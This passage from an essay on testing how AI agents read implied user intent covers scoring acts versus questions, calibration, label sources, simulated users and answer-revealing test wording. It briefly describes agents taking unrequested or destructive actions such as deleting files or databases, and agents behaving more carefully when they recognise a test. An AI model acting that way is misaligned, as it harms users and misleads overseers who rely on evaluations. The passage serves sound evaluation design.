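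Some of the loss may have come from rewording in general, because even a plain, shortened version of the requests, intended as a control, lowered success in the conversations by 9.0 points.

The scoring also treated asking as a failure. An agent that responded to a hint with "Shall I move the meeting?" would have failed because it hadn't moved the meeting, although asking may be sensible if the hint is unclear and a mistake would be serious. Every rewritten message did contain a request, so an agent that treated all remarks as requests would not have been penalised. A fuller test would add remarks that sound like hints but aren't, such as the news about Priya's Tuesdays from a user who has already moved the meeting.

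User studies of implied meaning can have the same gap. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) compared language models' ordinary replies with replies the models wrote after receiving guidance about implied intent. With that guidance, a model might treat "I don't know how to start this assignment" as a request for help with the first step. People rated the guided replies as more relevant and of higher quality, and in a follow-up, a new group shown selected pairs preferred the guided reply more often.

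This is good evidence that people like a system to notice what they imply. But the researchers had written the messages to imply something, so the experiment did little to test whether the models would find a hidden request where there was none. For example, somebody who only wanted to complain about an assignment might not welcome a study plan.

### Separate scores for each error

To measure over-reading, a tester counts how often the system acts in cases where the user didn't want it to. To measure under-reading, the tester counts how often it does nothing in cases where the user did want something. Questions need a count of their own, because they prevent both errors at a cost. The decision rule gives each result a value:

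| | System acts | System asks | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wanted the act | *B* | *B* − *k* | 0 |
| User didn't want it | −*C* | −*k* | 0 |

The table assumes that users answer correctly. If they don't, the tester should score what the system does after the answer and subtract *k*.

Suppose two agents face the same 100 situations, and the user wants the act in 38 of them. The bold agent never asks, and it acts in all 38 and in 4 of the other 62. The cautious agent acts without asking in 20 of the 38, asks before acting in the other 18, and also asks in 20 of the 62 where the user doesn't want the act. If each wanted act adds *B* = 1 and each question subtracts *k* = 0.2, the cautious agent scores 30.4 however harmful an unwanted act would be. The bold agent scores 37.6 if each unwanted act does a harm of 0.1, but only 2.0 if the harm is 9. The cautious agent scores higher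 whenever the harm is above 1.9.

A company should weight these situations before averaging them. Otherwise, an agent could delete a few databases and still score well because it is excellent at guessing which font people want.

Tests also need to be larger when errors are more serious. If a wrong action has a harm of 9 and asking a question has a harm of 0.2, a system should act without asking only if it would be wrong less than 2.2% of the time. It would have to get 134 such cases right in a row for a tester to be 95% confident that its error rate was below that limit. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases, which would have been too few.

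A tester also needs to know why an agent did the wrong thing. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks. An agent that deletes every file after a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, whereas one that meant to delete a single temporary file but named the wrong folder has made an execution error. According to Mowshowitz, the current version combines the two risks as failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate. He is right for this kind of test, since better interpretation would prevent only the misunderstanding. The tester can often tell which failure occurred by having the agent state its plan before it acts.

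### Checking a system's confidence

The decision rule works only if the system's probabilities are about right. A tester can check them by having the system estimate how likely the user is to want an act, then asking the user. If the system is well calibrated, users will have wanted the act in about 70% of the cases where its estimate was 70%.

Suppose a system estimates a 90% chance that users want an act, but they want it in only 70% of those cases. If a wanted act adds 1, an unwanted act subtracts 1 and asking first subtracts 0.2, the system should act without asking when the probability that the user wants the act is above 80%. Its estimate is above 80%, so it acts, and gains 0.4 per case on average instead of the 0.5 it would have gained by asking. Once the company knows about the error, it can have the harness treat the system's 90% estimates as 70%, at least for similar users and tasks.

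A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to distinguish an interested customer's tap from a slip. In the invented shop, this would be true of a system that gave every tap a probability of 38%. The squared penalty from the example of the robot and the grass measures both calibration and the ability to distinguish taps. The average penalty per tap would be 0.24 for a system that always gave 38%, 0.62 for one that always gave 100%, and zero for one that could always tell the two kinds of tap apart.

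Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. An agent might assign a 70% probability that a user wants an act, both when the user drops a hint and when the user fails to answer a question. If users want the act after 90% of the hints and 50% of the silences, and the two are equally common, the agent under-reads hints and over-reads silence but looks perfectly calibrated on average. The tester should therefore check each kind of behaviour and each group of users separately, since a pause means something different when it comes from a person who stutters.

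### Who decides what the user meant

Testers can ask users what they meant, but the answer can depend on when they ask. A programmer who said "It seems hacky" may remember the remark as a request if they liked the agent's new code, but as a question if the code broke something. It is better to ask before the user sees the result, although the interruption may change what the user does next.

Another method is to assign people an intention in advance. An experimenter could give them a shopping list and record everything they tap. Most taps on items off the list would then be slips. This would provide some of the reliable labels that Tolomei and colleagues thought impossible to obtain for real advertisements. But people working through a list may tap more carefully than people passing the time on a bus.

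Many tests rely on other people's judgment instead. In *DRInQ*, GPT-4o wrote each situation to convey a particular meaning, and the most common human interpretation matched that meaning 81% of the time in an ordinary sample. Arai and Ren sensibly used the human interpretation as the right answer. But a real speaker can mean something that four out of five onlookers would miss, and an assistant that knows the speaker well might understand it.

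Disagreement between onlookers is useful information, but testers often discard it. Arai and Ren dropped examples on which fewer than four of five people agreed, and Feng and colleagues removed debatable items from their test of stored preferences. A system should ask most often in these cases, and a test without them can't show whether it recognises when it is uncertain. If three of five people think a remark was a request, the tester could keep the remark, treat *p* as very roughly 60%, and use the decision rule to find the best response.

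Companies increasingly leave the grading to a language model, which may share the mistakes of the model it grades. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the company checked the rubrics its automatic grader uses to judge whether replies comply with the Model Spec. People labelled hypothetical replies as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the rubrics' results. When the two differed, the researchers looked for an error in the rubric, the grader or the human label. The same procedure would work for judgments of what a user meant, provided some of the labels came from the users themselves.

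### Simulated users who never slip

Testing with real users is expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Unless its instructions say otherwise, a simulated user may never send a message by accident, and may answer every question immediately and correctly. In the decision rule, its slip rate is then zero, *a* is 1, *e* is 0 and asking is almost no burden. An agent tuned on such users would treat every click as deliberate and ask too many questions.

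Testers can add slips, but they have to be more realistic than the random misclicks Li and colleagues simulated. Recordings of real pauses and logs of real taps are better sources, and they can also show how often slips occur on different devices.

The tester should then vary the slip rate and see whether the system's behaviour changes. In the invented shop, 86% of taps are wanted at a slip rate of 0.3%, but 38% are at a rate of 3%. For an act with a harm of 0.4, a system should act on the tap at the lower rate and ask at the higher one. A system that does the same at both rates isn't accounting for how often people slip, even if it happens to be right at one of them.

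### Wording that gives the answer away

A test can also make the right interpretation too easy to find. If the scenario says that the user "accidentally" clicked or "has not approved" a deletion, the system doesn't have to infer the user's intent from their behaviour. Agents in OverEager-Bench took more unrequested actions when the scenario had no explicit wording about consent. The prepared replies in PairPref may also have made the right interpretation easier for models to find.

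Less obvious clues can also reveal the right response. If typos appear only in the half of the test where nothing should change, a system can learn to treat them as a sign to carry on as before. The test should therefore include messages that contain both a typo and a real correction, such as "sorry, I meent Milan". A tester can also look for unintended clues by giving a separate model only part of each item, such as the user's remark without the situation. If that model can predict the right response much better than chance, the remark alone reveals too much.

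Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would at work. Under the current Model Spec, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise, but KIberblick notes that OpenAI admits the models in use don't yet fully follow the Spec. Testers can reduce the problem by placing a few test situations inside ordinary sessions. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested people this way, and a tester could do the same with an agent by adding a stray click or an unanswered question to an hour of normal work.
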